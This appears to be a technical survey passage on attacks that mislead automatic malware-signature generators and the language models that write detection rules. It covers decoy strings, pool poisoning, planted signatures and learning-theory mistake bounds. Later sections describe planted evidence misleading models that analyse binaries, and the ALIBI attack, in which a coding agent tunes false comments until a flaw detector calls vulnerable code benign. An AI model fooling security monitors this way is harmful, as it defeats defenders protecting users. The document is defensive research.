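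To guard against this, Autograph has a training period in which a person reviews its signatures and blacklists any that match normal traffic. Autograph then does not use any block that lies inside a blacklisted string. Chung and Mok evaded the blacklist by sending fragments of the request. Suppose Autograph normally cuts a request into ABCD and EFGH, and both are blacklisted. If a fragment starts at D, a block ending after D would be shorter than the minimum length, so Autograph continues to the next cut point and produces DEFGH. This block lies inside neither blacklisted string but occurs in every full request.

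An outsider doesn't know where the cut points are, so Chung and Mok used random fragments. In each round, their two attacking machines sent 30 fragments, each fragment over 50 connections. They targeted three pages on the University of Texas computer science website. The blacklist already held every block from the requests for those pages and for five related ones. When the fragments were at least as long as Autograph's minimum block, at least eight of ten rounds produced a signature that blocked the target, at every block-size setting they tried.

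Chung and Mok ran these tests on recorded traffic from the attacking machines, so the pool contained no real scans or worms to compete with the fragments. They expected twenty machines and more repetitions to overcome such competition, which is plausible but untested. An attack on a single page could also have blocked the whole site for anyone using Internet Explorer. Chung and Mok had copied their requests from that browser, and many of the signatures matched every request it sent, presumably because the fragments included standard lines that the browser adds to each one.

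### Accurate detection was not enough

Chung and Mok analysed eight more systems without running them. To mislead some of these, an attacker would need little more than traffic between the right addresses. EarlyBird, for example, looked for 40-byte strings sent from at least 30 sources to at least 30 destinations, and Chung and Mok believed an attacker could forge the source addresses.

Other systems had much better evidence that an attack was under way. FLIPS, which protects web servers, keeps a cache of odd-looking requests and runs a monitor that raises an alarm only when injected code tries to execute. After an alarm, it captures about 1,000 bytes of the injected material and searches the cache for the most similar request, which becomes the signature. If *C* is the length of the longest string that two items share, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are their lengths, their similarity is

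$$\frac{2C}{S_1 + S_2}.$$

The attacker sends two requests. The first is an ordinary request of 475 bytes with 100 bytes of gibberish at the end, which gets it into the cache. The second is a real exploit of about 1,050 bytes, with a copy of the first request where the malicious code would go. The monitor correctly raises an alarm and stops the exploit. But the 1,000 captured bytes contain the 575-byte first request, which scores 2 × 575 / (575 + 1,000), or 0.73. The exploit scores about 0.56 by the same formula because it is longer, so FLIPS adopts the first request as its signature. The ordinary request, without the gibberish, matches that signature with a score of 0.90, and FLIPS blocks it from then on.

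Newsome and colleagues recommended taint analysis for keeping fake flows out of the pool, but TaintCheck, a system based on it, had a similar weakness. Its proposed signatures were three bytes from the address that an exploit writes into memory. An attacker could alter a real exploit so that those bytes matched part of a legitimate request.

Chung and Mok traced the problem to what they called semantic-free signature generation: the programs generated signatures without analyzing what each piece of traffic contributed to the attack. They thought only Vigilante seemed resistant. It replays the attack in a sandbox, records how the input takes control of the program, and writes a filter for inputs that would do the same. A harmless page request would not take control of the program, so the filter should let it through. This approach is similar to the remedy for red herrings and has the same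 drawback, which is that the defender has to run the vulnerable software.

### Signatures for pages that do not exist yet

An easier remedy would be to test each new signature on a benign corpus and reject any that match it. Chung and Mok objected that this takes too much memory and time, noting that Polygraph could need nearly ten minutes with a corpus of five days' web traffic. That is a long delay when a worm is spreading, but not for an analyst writing a rule to detect a malware family.

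Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an attacker can target future traffic. They call this a type II allergy attack. The signature matches nothing in the corpus because the legitimate content it will block has not appeared yet. EarlyBird's designers had already described how someone who knows the contents of an unreleased document could simulate a worm containing phrases from it, so that the defender would block the document on release.

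Often the attacker would not need inside knowledge. Chung and Mok noted that news sites put the date in their web addresses and that Microsoft numbered its security bulletins in sequence. An attacker could induce a signature that matches tomorrow's news addresses or the next bulletin's number, and it would produce no false positives when the defender tested it. They did not run this attack, but the reasoning holds for any defender who tests a signature only once, before deploying it.

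In a second paper, published in 2007, Chung and Mok argued that the problem went deeper than a failure to check signatures against a corpus of normal traffic. They presented two advanced allergy attacks that such checks cannot stop if normal traffic has certain characteristics, which they said were common in practice. They also proposed a way to measure the damage, based on PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links that lead to them.

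Testing a signature against a corpus of harmless traffic can miss false positives on rarely visited pages, even if those pages already exist. The corpus may contain no requests for such a page. If it does contain some, a test that tolerates a small share of false positives will still pass a signature that blocks only that page. The blocked page may be important, such as the download page for an urgent security update.

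### False detections that spread between antivirus companies

Antivirus companies receive far more files than their analysts can examine, so they have long looked at one another's verdicts. Many use VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of scanners and shares the file with the companies behind them. If one company wrongly flags a harmless file, another can therefore end up writing a rule that blocks it.

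Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, demonstrated this to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. According to its own account in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, its staff created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them to Kaspersky's scanner, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Ten days later, other companies were flagging all ten, with as many as 14 flagging the same file. A German computer magazine had earlier tried this on a single file with Kaspersky's help, and more than 20 scanners flagged it some months later.

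Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers with huge collections of files could not check each one, so they partly relied on what most scanners reported. A company that correctly ignored a harmless file could lose marks for missing it, which gave companies a reason to copy each other's detections.

Researchers at ESET, a rival that had not flagged the files, thought the demonstration proved less than it seemed to. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one company had only marked them as suspicious in its online scanner. Some alarms might have come from general rules that reacted to unusual programs, a possibility Kaspersky also acknowledged. Kaspersky's account gives no figures for the ten files for which it had added no false detection, which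 would have been the natural comparison. At least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. ESET suggested this might be a side effect of the demonstration, perhaps because a company had written a rule for the compiler's traces.

An accident that spring provided clearer evidence of copying. Panda Security had published a harmless file that let customers check their connection to its servers, and had set its own scanner to flag it. On 20 March, Kaspersky's scanner began to identify the file as Bredolab, an unrelated piece of malware. By mid-May, 22 more scanners were flagging it, 14 of them as Bredolab. General rules might explain why so many scanners flagged the file, but not why so many gave it the same wrong name. Some of the scanners may have used the same licensed detection engine, so the 14 matching results were not necessarily independent.

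### Doctored copies of real programs

In August 2015, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of secretly tricking competitors into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said Kaspersky's engineers took a common program, inserted malicious code and sent the altered copy to VirusTotal anonymously. If a rival's scanner then detected the copy by features it shared with the original, it would flag the original too.

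Someone certainly carried out attacks of this kind. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, iTnews' version of Menn's story, includes an account from Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's malware research. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software quarantined customers' printer code. Batchelder took about six hours to find that the code closely resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had already classed as malicious. His team then found thousands of altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions. AVG received such files in waves, usually four times a year for about four years, until early 2013.

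Kaspersky Lab denied any part in this and described itself as another victim. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), called the accusations complete nonsense. He wrote that in 2012 the company repeatedly received altered copies of the programs for Steam, a gaming service, and for two other popular services, with malicious code placed exactly where automatic analysis would look for it. The company's systems correctly judged the copies malicious and stored them. The false alarms began only in November, when the real developers released updates that resembled the stored copies. The effect was much like that of a type II allergy attack, because the files that the company wrongly blocked did not exist when it added the altered copies to its database.

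The evidence against Kaspersky Lab is thin. Both accusers were anonymous and declined to give details of any particular attack, and Reuters had no evidence connecting the company to the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers. Boris Sharov, who ran the rival Russian firm Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he was not convinced. He also said that Dr.Web had once sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files, which it openly described as clean. Seven products flagged the files at once, and half of all products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web's own product never did. Kaspersky's public demonstration in 2010 does not make it more likely that the company carried out the alleged attacks, because it used purpose-made files that nobody needed and the company announced what it had done.

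The industry responded by trusting shared verdicts less. AVG said the bad samples stopped causing it problems after it installed special filters and improved its detection engine. VirusTotal (2015) began collecting files from large software developers. It labelled these files as known software when it passed them to antivirus companies, and notified any company whose scanner flagged one. This protects a new release only if the developer supplies it early enough.

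### Planting an existing signature in someone else's data

In an allergy attack, the attacker causes the defender to write a rule that blocks harmless activity. An attacker can also exploit an existing rule that correctly detects malware, by planting matching content in harmless data. *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this without access to the antivirus company's signatures.

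They began with malware that a scanner recognised and altered one part of the file at a time. If the scanner no longer flagged the file, the altered part contained something the signature needed, so they divided that part further until they had found the individual bytes. They then aligned the results from samples that the scanner had given the same name. They tested the method on ClamAV, an open-source scanner whose signatures are public. Three-quarters of the byte patterns they recovered differed from the originals by 4% or less.

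The group applied the method to ClamAV and four commercial scanners, using 9,969 malware samples. On average, it recovered a byte pattern for 38% of the malware names a scanner assigned. Most of the other names depended on a hash of a file or of a large part of it, which an attacker cannot usefully plant elsewhere. The group inserted 1,147 recovered patterns into harmless Windows programs, and 784 (68%) set off the scanner. The share ranged from 95% for ClamAV to 23% for one commercial scanner, which seems to have checked more often whether a pattern appeared in a plausible place.

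One recovered pattern included the Windows product key of a well-known malware-analysis sandbox. Some malware looks for that key to check whether researchers are watching it. The key is a useful clue to malware, but a harmless file may also contain it.

An attacker who could already edit a victim's files would have little use for this technique. Wressnegger and colleagues therefore looked for programs that store text from strangers, and demonstrated three attacks with signatures made up of ordinary text:

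- **Login records.** Linux systems record the username from each failed login. An attacker who has been guessing passwords can finish by entering a ClamAV signature as the username. If the administrator has set ClamAV to delete or quarantine infected files, it removes the log and the evidence of the guessing.
- **Email.** The mail program Thunderbird keeps many messages in one file. A single message containing the right text can lead a scanner to delete or quarantine the whole inbox.
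- **Browser cookies.** A website can choose the name of a cookie, which the Chrome browser stored unencoded in a shared database. A scanner that blocks the database forces the user to log in to other sites again, and the attacker can then try to interfere with the login.

A message containing planted text could usually pass a mail server's scanner and then set off a scanner from another company, because only about 5% of the recovered signatures fully overlapped with one from another company. Something similar had already happened outside the laboratory in 2014, when Microsoft's antivirus software removed Bitcoin's shared transaction record from users' computers because it contained the signature of an old virus called Stoned. Nobody has established whether that was an attack.

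A malware author could combine the two approaches by including a distinctive line of text in the malware, waiting for defenders to write a rule that relies on it, and then planting the line in other people's files. Wressnegger and colleagues didn't need to try this because existing signatures contained enough suitable text.

Defenders can end an allergy attack by withdrawing the bad rule, without weakening detection. In this attack, the rule still catches real malware, so withdrawing it would let that malware through. Wressnegger and colleagues suggested limiting each signature to the file types in which the malware occurs, and exempting some important files from automatic quarantine. In the longer term, they wanted scanners to check that a matching pattern was part of working malicious code. Application developers could help by storing each email or cookie in a separate file, though that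 would be impractical for entries in a login record.

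## Is there a limit to learning rules from an attacker's samples?

The attacks on Polygraph, Hamsa and Autograph each exploited a particular design, so a better algorithm might have escaped them. Newsome and colleagues doubted that ad hoc repairs would be enough. In 2006 they called for pattern-extraction algorithms with a proven limit on the number of mistakes they could make, and suggested starting from Winnow, an existing learning algorithm with such a limit. Two years later, Venkataraman and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any pattern-extraction algorithm to make at least a certain number of mistakes, under assumptions that most such systems shared.

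### The learning game

The proof uses a standard model from learning theory, in which a learner makes one prediction at a time. The signature generator has already had some initial training. In each round:

1. The attacker presents a byte string.
2. The generator predicts whether the string is malicious or benign.
3. The generator learns the correct answer and can revise its signature.

The generator makes a mistake when it misses an attack or flags a harmless string. The attacker does best by presenting only one new string between updates, because every string gives the generator information.

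The true signature is a conjunction of *n* critical tokens, all of which the exploit needs. The attacker cannot change them but can surround them with other tokens. Venkataraman and colleagues define the reflecting set of a critical token as all the tokens that, on the generator's current evidence, are as likely as the critical one to belong to the true signature. If each reflecting set has *r* members, there are *r*ⁿ candidate signatures, all equally likely on that evidence to be the true one.

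The size of a token's reflecting set can vary between generators. A generator that checks only how rare each token is in normal traffic might be unable to tell `aaaa` from `cccc`, `eeee` or `gggg`. If it also checked how rare pairs of tokens are, it might rule out two of them. Red herrings, pool poisoning and noise injection all enlarge these sets. The decoys need not match the real tokens' statistics exactly, as long as they keep the generator from finding the true signature. Venkataraman and colleagues argued that attackers could find reflecting sets for the generators of the time, and probably for any generator that relies on traffic statistics, because so many patterns in normal traffic are rare.

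Some of the assumptions favor the defender. Every label is correct, as it might be if the defender confirmed each attack with taint analysis, and the generator can learn any kind of rule, not only conjunctions. The attacker knows the generator's algorithm and features, but not necessarily its settings.

### Four candidates and two mistakes

Suppose that every worm sample so far has contained `aaaa`, `bbbb`, `cccc` and `dddd`, and that all four are rare in harmless traffic. The exploit needs either `aaaa` or `cccc`, and either `bbbb` or `dddd`, but the generator does not know which. Four signatures fit every sample:

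- `aaaa` and `bbbb`
- `aaaa` and `dddd`
- `cccc` and `bbbb`
- `cccc` and `dddd`

The attacker now sends a string that contains everything except `cccc`. If the exploit needs `aaaa`, this string is malicious, and if it needs `cccc`, the string is harmless. Whichever answer the generator gives, it is wrong under two of the four candidates, both of which fit all the samples so far. If one of those two is the true signature, the generator has made a mistake it could not have avoided. A second string, with everything except `dddd`, can force another such mistake, and only one candidate remains after that.

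With larger reflecting sets, the attacker takes one set at a time and repeatedly leaves out half of its remaining members. Each mistake halves the set, so the attacker can force log₂ *r* mistakes per set and *n* log₂ *r* in total. This strategy is common in learning theory. In *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2024), for example, an adversary contradicts every prediction as long as some function still fits all its answers.

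A real attacker cannot decide after each prediction which tokens the exploit needs. But a generator that cannot tell the members of a reflecting set apart will guess wrong about half the time. The attacker can therefore expect to cause half as many mistakes as one who could decide after each prediction, even if the generator chooses at random.

### How many mistakes?

The last column of the table gives the bounds for a worm with four critical tokens and 100 decoys for each, so *r* is 101. The total of 400 decoys matches the number of red herrings in the simulated worm that Newsome and colleagues used against Polygraph.

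| Type of generator | Minimum the attacker can force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | *n* log₂ *r* mistakes | About 27 |
| Randomized | ½ *n* log₂ *r* mistakes on average | About 13 |
| Allows at most *t* false positives | (*n* − *t*)(*r* − 1) missed attacks | 400 if *t* = 0 |
| Allows at most *t* false negatives | *r*^(*n*/(*t*+1)) − 1 false positives | About 104 million if *t* = 0 |

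The last two bounds hold when *t* is smaller than *n*.

No algorithm can do better than the first bound in the worst case, but one can match it. A program could list all the candidates and take a majority vote. Every mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining candidates, so the program would make at most 27 mistakes in the example, but it would have to track 104 million candidates. Winnow doesn't need such a list, and it makes on the order of *n*(log *r* + log *n*) mistakes, or about 35 here.

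A filter that drops traffic must produce very few false positives, so few defenders could use either method as it stands, since both produce false positives as well as missing attacks. A generator that allows no false positives has to require every token it has not yet ruled out. In the dropped red herring attack, the attacker exploits this by omitting one decoy at a time, so 400 decoys lead to 400 missed attacks. Polygraph's conjunction signatures failed so badly partly because they were so cautious about false positives.

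A generator that must never miss an attack can be forced to make far more errors. It has to flag every string that matches any remaining candidate, and the attacker can send harmless strings that each match a different one. The two bounds differ so much because the generator learns more from a malicious sample than from a harmless one. Any token missing from a malicious sample cannot be critical, but a harmless string shows only that at least one critical token is missing, not which one. But allowing the generator to miss three attacks lowers the minimum number of false positives in the example from 104 million to 100.

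### Where the limit is weaker

These bounds apply when the generator must classify every possible string correctly, including strange ones that only an attacker would send. Venkataraman and colleagues also considered an easier task, in which the generator must correctly classify only attacks and the harmless traffic that regularly occurs. The difficulty then depends on the overlap ratio *d*, the fraction of critical tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If a signature has ten tokens and at most five of them occur together in harmless requests, *d* is 0.5.

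For generators that add up weighted evidence, as Polygraph's Bayes signatures do, the minimum falls to log *r* / log(1/*d*) mistakes, or a quarter of that on average for randomized ones. With ten critical tokens and *r* = 101, an attacker can force about 67 mistakes in the original game, 44 in the easier one if *d* is 0.9, and 7 if *d* is 0.5. Venkataraman and colleagues concluded that pattern extraction may work for exploits whose tokens overlap little with normal traffic, provided that few samples have the wrong label. This is not certain, because a lower minimum does not guarantee that any practical generator will achieve it.

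Even in the original game, the mistakes eventually stop because each one gives the generator information, the generator can revise its signature, and the true signature never changes. If any of these conditions fails, the mistakes may continue indefinitely.

How much damage a finite number of mistakes does depends on what happens between updates. Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*, modelled a worm that spreads while the defender's filter learns from samples. After *l* samples, the filter misses a share of attacks equal to

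$$\left(\frac{A}{l+A}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where *A* delays learning and α sets how fast the miss rate then falls. They showed that the defender contains the worm only if α is greater than 1. With 350,000 vulnerable machines, the scanning rate of the Code Red worm and a defender who captured one malicious packet in a thousand, the worm stopped at about 80 machines when α was 2 and *A* was 1,000. When α was 1, the number of infected machines never levelled off. Faster scanning did not raise the final total, because it also gave the defender samples sooner.

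Valizadeh and van Dijk left out attackers who deliberately mislead the filter, saying that nobody had yet seen such attacks in the wild. That may only be because few defenders relied on automatic generators. In their model, decoys would probably act much like a larger *A*, which raises the maximum number of infected machines almost in proportion. Forcing a few dozen mistakes might gain an attacker little against a filter that updates within seconds, but it would gain weeks against a company that revises its rules once a day.

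The bounds are also worst cases over everything an attacker could do, and a limited attacker may force far fewer mistakes. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) describes a specially constructed problem with inputs of *b* bits, in which one adversary can force 2ᵇ/4 mistakes on any learner. If the adversary has somewhat less computing power, a learner can keep its mistakes to a tiny fraction of that. This does little to help the writers of detection rules, because an attacker needs almost no computation to leave out half of a list of decoys.

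### Does the limit apply to language models?

Venkataraman and colleagues did not consider language models, so applying their theorem to models that write rules takes some interpretation. The theorem covers every algorithm, so a model cannot avoid the limit by finding patterns more cleverly. But a model can also use information from outside the sample pool. It may identify `HTTP/1.1` as part of the protocol, a certain string as the output of a common compiler, or a block of text as something the program never uses. The theorem would still hold, but the reflecting sets would be smaller.

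Outside knowledge could help a great deal. If a model could dismiss 95 of every 100 decoys in the example, *r* would fall from 101 to 6. The minimum for a generator that allows no false positives would drop from 400 missed attacks to 20, and the general minimum from about 27 mistakes to 10. If a model always recognised the critical tokens, its reflecting sets would have size one and every bound in the table would be zero. Outside knowledge can also supply what the samples lack, such as the second removal command in Cai and colleagues' rule for Windows Defender.

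The benefit of prior knowledge depends on whether it is right. A rule writer could give each candidate signature a probability in advance and then predict by weighted vote. Each mistake would rule out candidates holding at least half of the remaining probability, but never the true signature. If the true signature started with probability π, the rule writer would make at most log₂(1/π) mistakes. Treating all 104 million candidates as equally likely gives a limit of 27. A model that gave the true signature a probability of one half would make at most one mistake. One that gave it a probability of one in a trillion could make up to 40, which is worse than having no prior knowledge, and if the model ruled out the true signature, there would be no limit. Language models do not write rules by this kind of vote, so the figures show only how misplaced confidence can increase the number of mistakes.

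Attackers can try to cause that misplaced confidence. Venkataraman and colleagues say their results also apply to generators that use other properties of an exploit, if the attacker can manipulate those properties. An attacker can manipulate much of what a model uses to judge code, including function names, comments, and code that looks important but never runs. A server address that the malware never contacts might work as a decoy even if a random string no longer does. The model's reflecting set would then be the features that look equally essential to it.

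*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) studies learning from a teacher who, when correcting a mistake, also points out a relevant feature. If these explanations are uninformative, the problem reduces to ordinary online learning. By analogy, a model's background knowledge would not help against decoys that it cannot distinguish from real features, and the original limit would apply in full.

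Attackers may also find a language model easier to predict than a classical generator. Polygraph's code was not public, but anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that RuleAutoPilot used, and test decoys on it without the defender knowing until it reliably puts them in its rules. Random variation in the model's output would make the attack less certain, but in the theorem randomness only halves the minimum. An attacker might also influence the model by planting material in its training data or in the references it retrieves.

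Two of the conditions that make the mistakes stop are also less likely to hold for rule writers. The first is that the true signature stays fixed. That is a fair assumption for network exploits, but Newsome and colleagues pointed out when they introduced Polygraph that the contents of a polymorphic virus file may be entirely arbitrary. Such files may have no critical tokens, so a content-based rule could fail again with each new version. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes an experimental worm that uses a language model to devise a different attack for each target. That could leave network exploits without a fixed signature too.

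The second is that the generator keeps learning from its mistakes. Newsome and colleagues warned that an attacker could prevent a generator from reaching an accurate signature if it used only the latest samples instead of everything it had collected. RuleAutoPilot's checks replay only the malware recording that a rule came from. If the malware's author later drops a decoy, the defender has to notice the missed attack and give the model both the old and the new samples. Given only the new ones, the model has no evidence that the decoy was dispensable, and it may build the next decoy into a rule just as readily.

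## Can decoys in malware samples mislead a language model?

A decoy string misleads a language model if it looks as important to the attack as the strings the attack needs. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by planting decoys in malware, having a model write detection rules from it, and removing the decoys to see which rules still work. The evidence comes from the guidance developers give their models, the logic of the rules, and experiments on models that analyse code for other purposes.

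### What a model looks for in a sample

*YARA-X Rule Authoring* is a set of instructions that the security company Trail of Bits wrote for models working in Claude Code. It ranks mutex names as the best strings for a rule, followed by paths on the attacker's server and then error messages. A mutex is a lock that a program creates under a chosen name, often to stop a second copy of itself from starting. The model should reject strings shorter than four bytes, the names of common Windows functions, and anything that also appears in Windows system files or other malware families, then build the rule from the remaining strings.

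These preferences make sense when nobody is trying to mislead the model, because malware authors tend to reuse such names. But an author can invent all three kinds of string with almost no effort. The malware can create a lock that nothing depends on, or contain an error message that it never displays. An invented name meets every criterion on the list, since it is long enough and appears in no system file or other malware.

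Other rule-writing systems choose from more material. In *LLMDYara* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud describe a system that extracts strings and also decompiles the malware, which turns its machine code back into something like source code. The system drops strings found in benign samples and functions that belong to known libraries. It then ranks the remaining functions, favouring those near the program's starting point and those that use encryption or sensitive system calls. The ranking also takes into account a function's size and the number of strings it uses. A model then picks the strings and marks the stretches of code worth matching. Wang and colleagues listed "unexpected string selection" among the problems they had to address in fine-tuning the model. An attacker might exploit the ranking by adding a large function that is full of sensitive calls but never runs,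 though the paper includes no test of this.

In RuleLLM, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to look for network addresses, file operations, encryption and attempts to gain higher privileges. In a package's metadata, they have it look for signs such as an empty description or a version number of 0.0. The attacker also writes all of this, and can change the version number in the next upload.

In a sandbox log, which records what malware does when it runs, a decoy would be an action the attack doesn't need, such as creating a file that the malware never reads. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, gave Gemini 3 Pro these logs and asked it to write a rule for each behaviour that set the sample apart from benign software. They argue that attackers find behaviour harder to change than the contents of a file. That is true of actions the attack needs, but a malware author can remove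 an unnecessary action as easily as an unnecessary string.

Classical generators put much more weight on frequency than language models do. *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (Raff, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) introduces AutoYara, which looks for sequences of eight or more bytes and groups the sequences and the samples that share them. To mislead it, a malware author would have to put the same decoy in many samples, but the decoy could be random bytes. A decoy for a language model has to look meaningful, but planting it in a single sample may be enough if the model writes its rule from that sample alone.

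Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches by adapting a generator that scores strings by measures such as rarity and randomness. The generator's precision was 47.8%, against 85.2% for RuleLLM. However, the generator's figures cannot all describe the same collection. At its reported recall of 66.6%, a precision of 47.8% would require about 1,190 false positives, more than twice the number of legitimate packages in the collection. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model chooses better strings than the generator does.

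### How many decoys a YARA rule can tolerate

Suppose a model writes the following rule from one sample of an invented password stealer. The comments show which strings are decoys, information the model would not have.

```
rule Example_Stealer {
  strings:
    $s1 = "Global\\KestrelLock77"            // decoy: mutex name
    $s2 = "C:\\build\\kestrel\\agent.pdb"    // decoy: build path
    $s3 = "kestrel: vault module failed"     // decoy: error message
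    $s4 = "/gate/upload.php?bid="            // where it sends passwords
    $s5 = "\\Default\\Login Data"            // where Chrome keeps them
  condition:
    uint16(0) == 0x5A4D and 2 of them
}
```

The author removes the three decoys from the next version. Two of the listed strings remain, so the rule still matches. If the condition had been `3 of them`, the rule would have missed the new version.

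In general, let a rule list *m* strings, of which *d* are decoys, and let it fire when at least *k* are present. After the attacker drops the decoys, it fires only if

$$m - d \ge k.$$

A low threshold therefore protects against dropped decoys, but it makes another attack easier. If *d* is at least *k*, the decoys alone can trigger the rule, and anyone who can get them into a harmless Windows program can make the defender block it. For the rule above, with five strings and three decoys, the outcomes are:

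| Strings required | New malware without the decoys | Harmless program with only the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | Blocked |
| 2 | Caught | Blocked |
| 3 | Missed | Blocked |
| 4 | Missed | Ignored |
| 5 | Missed | Ignored |

No threshold avoids both errors here. The threshold *k* would have to be greater than *d* but no greater than *m* − *d*, which is possible only if fewer than half of the strings are decoys. With two decoys among the five, a threshold of three would work.

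Trail of Bits recommends that a rule require all its strings when each is common and only the combination is suspicious. Such a rule fails if even one of the strings is a decoy. If each string is unique to the malware, Trail of Bits recommends accepting any one of them. A model that mistook the decoys for unique strings might choose that condition, and the rule would still work as long as one real string remained. But real strings are often less distinctive than invented ones. Backup programs and browsers may contain the path to Chrome's password file, so a rule that accepted any one string could flag them. Trail of Bits also suggests requiring every string in a core group and at least one from a second group, but that rule fails if a decoy gets into the core group.

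### Strings from shared libraries

A rule can also block harmless programs even if nobody has planted decoys. Malware often includes code from open-source libraries, along with the strings in that code. If a rule requires *k* strings to match and at least *k* of its strings come from one library, it matches every program that contains those strings and meets the rule's other conditions.

Trail of Bits reproduces a rule for detecting the Mac malware ProtonRAT. The rule lists two names from a networking library, `SRWebSocket` and `SocketRocket`, and also requires a phrase tied to the malware's behaviour, such as `SSH tunnel not launched`. Without that requirement, it would flag any Mac program that contained either name. In another case, rules that accepted any of several network-related strings, including `fetch` and `http`, matched virtually all web applications. The corrected rules required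 a path to stored credentials, a network call and a destination for the stolen data.

Filters like those in yarGen and LLMDYara should remove strings from well-known libraries. To make the defender block a particular product, an attacker could instead build the malware with an obscure library that the product also uses. No published test shows this misleading a language model, but models do choose features that are too common even when nobody is attacking them. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* reports false-positive rates of 5.3% for RuleXploit and 0.5% for GRIDAI, and attributes them to rules that match broad patterns in web requests.

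Saul and colleagues traced one such mistake. Gemini had labelled a harmless program as malware, partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When they had the model turn that suspicion into a rule, the rule flagged 158 of 7,006 benign files, or 2.3%. They discarded every rule that matched any of the 7,006 files, failed to run properly or missed its own sample. This left 8,648 of 13,998 rules, which together still flagged an average of 1.6% of benign files in later months.

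### Tests on related systems

The closest thing to a test of decoys on a model that writes detection rules is a measure of how easily attackers could evade its rules. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) assesses a system at Sublime Security that writes rules to detect malicious email. The paper's robustness score is lower for rules that rely on exact matches to domains, network addresses or file hashes, and higher for rules that use approximate matches or test behaviour, such as how often a sender has written before. The model's rules scored about the same as those of human experts.

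However, the score depends on a rule's form, not on whether the attack needs the features the rule matches. A rule that relied on a planted behaviour would count as robust until the attacker dropped that behaviour. Bertiger and colleagues left tests against adversaries to future work.

**Planted evidence in compiled programs.** *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether text in a program could make a model report an ability the program did not have. The test programs were harmless and came in pairs that passed the same checks of their behaviour. One program in each pair contained misleading material, such as a string suggesting that it could steal credentials. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote reports on 20 programs and cited records to support their claims. An automatic check accepted a claim if enough suitable records backed it.

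Neither model made the false claim in any of the 40 reports when the false evidence was plain text. When the models saw several views of the same planted item, the check accepted the false claim in 23 of 40 cases because it counted each view as separate support.

Santos-Grueiro then used the output of three real analysis tools (Ghidra, r2pipe and angr) on 16 more programs. With all three outputs combined, the check accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. On a subset of eight programs, it accepted no false claims when the models were given one tool's output at a time. It also accepted all 16 true claims with Ghidra alone, but only nine with r2pipe alone and five with angr alone. The experiment does not show why combining the tools had such a large effect, because the amount of repetition, the tool labels and the prominence of the planted item changed together.

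Many analysts would give a rule writer a list of strings, decompiled code and a summary, and all three could contain the same decoy. A model might mistake the repetition for confirmation. When given the combined reports, the model also repeated the false claim in its free-text answers in all 32 cases. That matters for a system like RuleLLM, which passes the model's written analysis to a second prompt that revises the rule.

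The result for plain text may not apply to rule writing, which Santos-Grueiro did not test. A model can correctly decline to conclude that a program steals credentials and still choose the planted string for a rule, because the string is distinctive.

An earlier part of the same work suggests that misleading material often has no effect. Four models without special protections accepted the planted target in 38 of 480 responses (7.9%). These cases mixed false evidence with embedded instructions, so the figure does not measure decoys alone.

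**Misleading names.** Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked models to predict the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. They renamed the functions and variables without changing what the code did. In one version the new names were meaningless, and in another they suggested the wrong purpose. The table shows the accuracy of the two strongest models, with 500 attempts in each cell.

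| Model | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Accuracy barely changed when the names were made meaningless, but misleading names lowered it by 11 or 12 percentage points for each model. The drop was larger in JavaScript, where the stronger model's accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. Expert programmers in an earlier study did better with misleading names than with the originals (56% against 40%), perhaps because they relied more on the structure of the code.

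In a larger set of functions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when the names were especially misleading. Accuracy peaked at about 55% among answers given with fairly low confidence and fell to about 33% at higher confidence. A defender could not safely filter out decoys by keeping only the features the model rated with high confidence.

These were small models from 2025, far weaker than the ones developers now use to write rules, and predicting a function's output is a different task from choosing what to match. Still, names matter in rule writing because malicious packages and scripts keep the names their authors chose. A model might base a rule on a function whose name suggests that it steals wallets, even though it doesn't and the malware's author can rename or delete it.

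**False comments.** *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack on models that check contributed code for security flaws. A coding agent influenced by a malicious user submits a C function that contains a real flaw and a comment like those developers write to explain why a warning is a false alarm. The agent tries versions of the comment on its own copy of the detector until one changes the verdict from vulnerable to benign. The comment does not affect the compiled program.

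Someone who publishes malicious packages could use the same approach against a model that writes detection rules, because comments remain in source code. A comment might describe a malicious function as a licence check, or an unused constant as the key to the attacker's server. Compilers discard comments, but the strings and any surviving function names in compiled malware could mislead the model in a similar way.

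### Can a model tell which strings are irrelevant?

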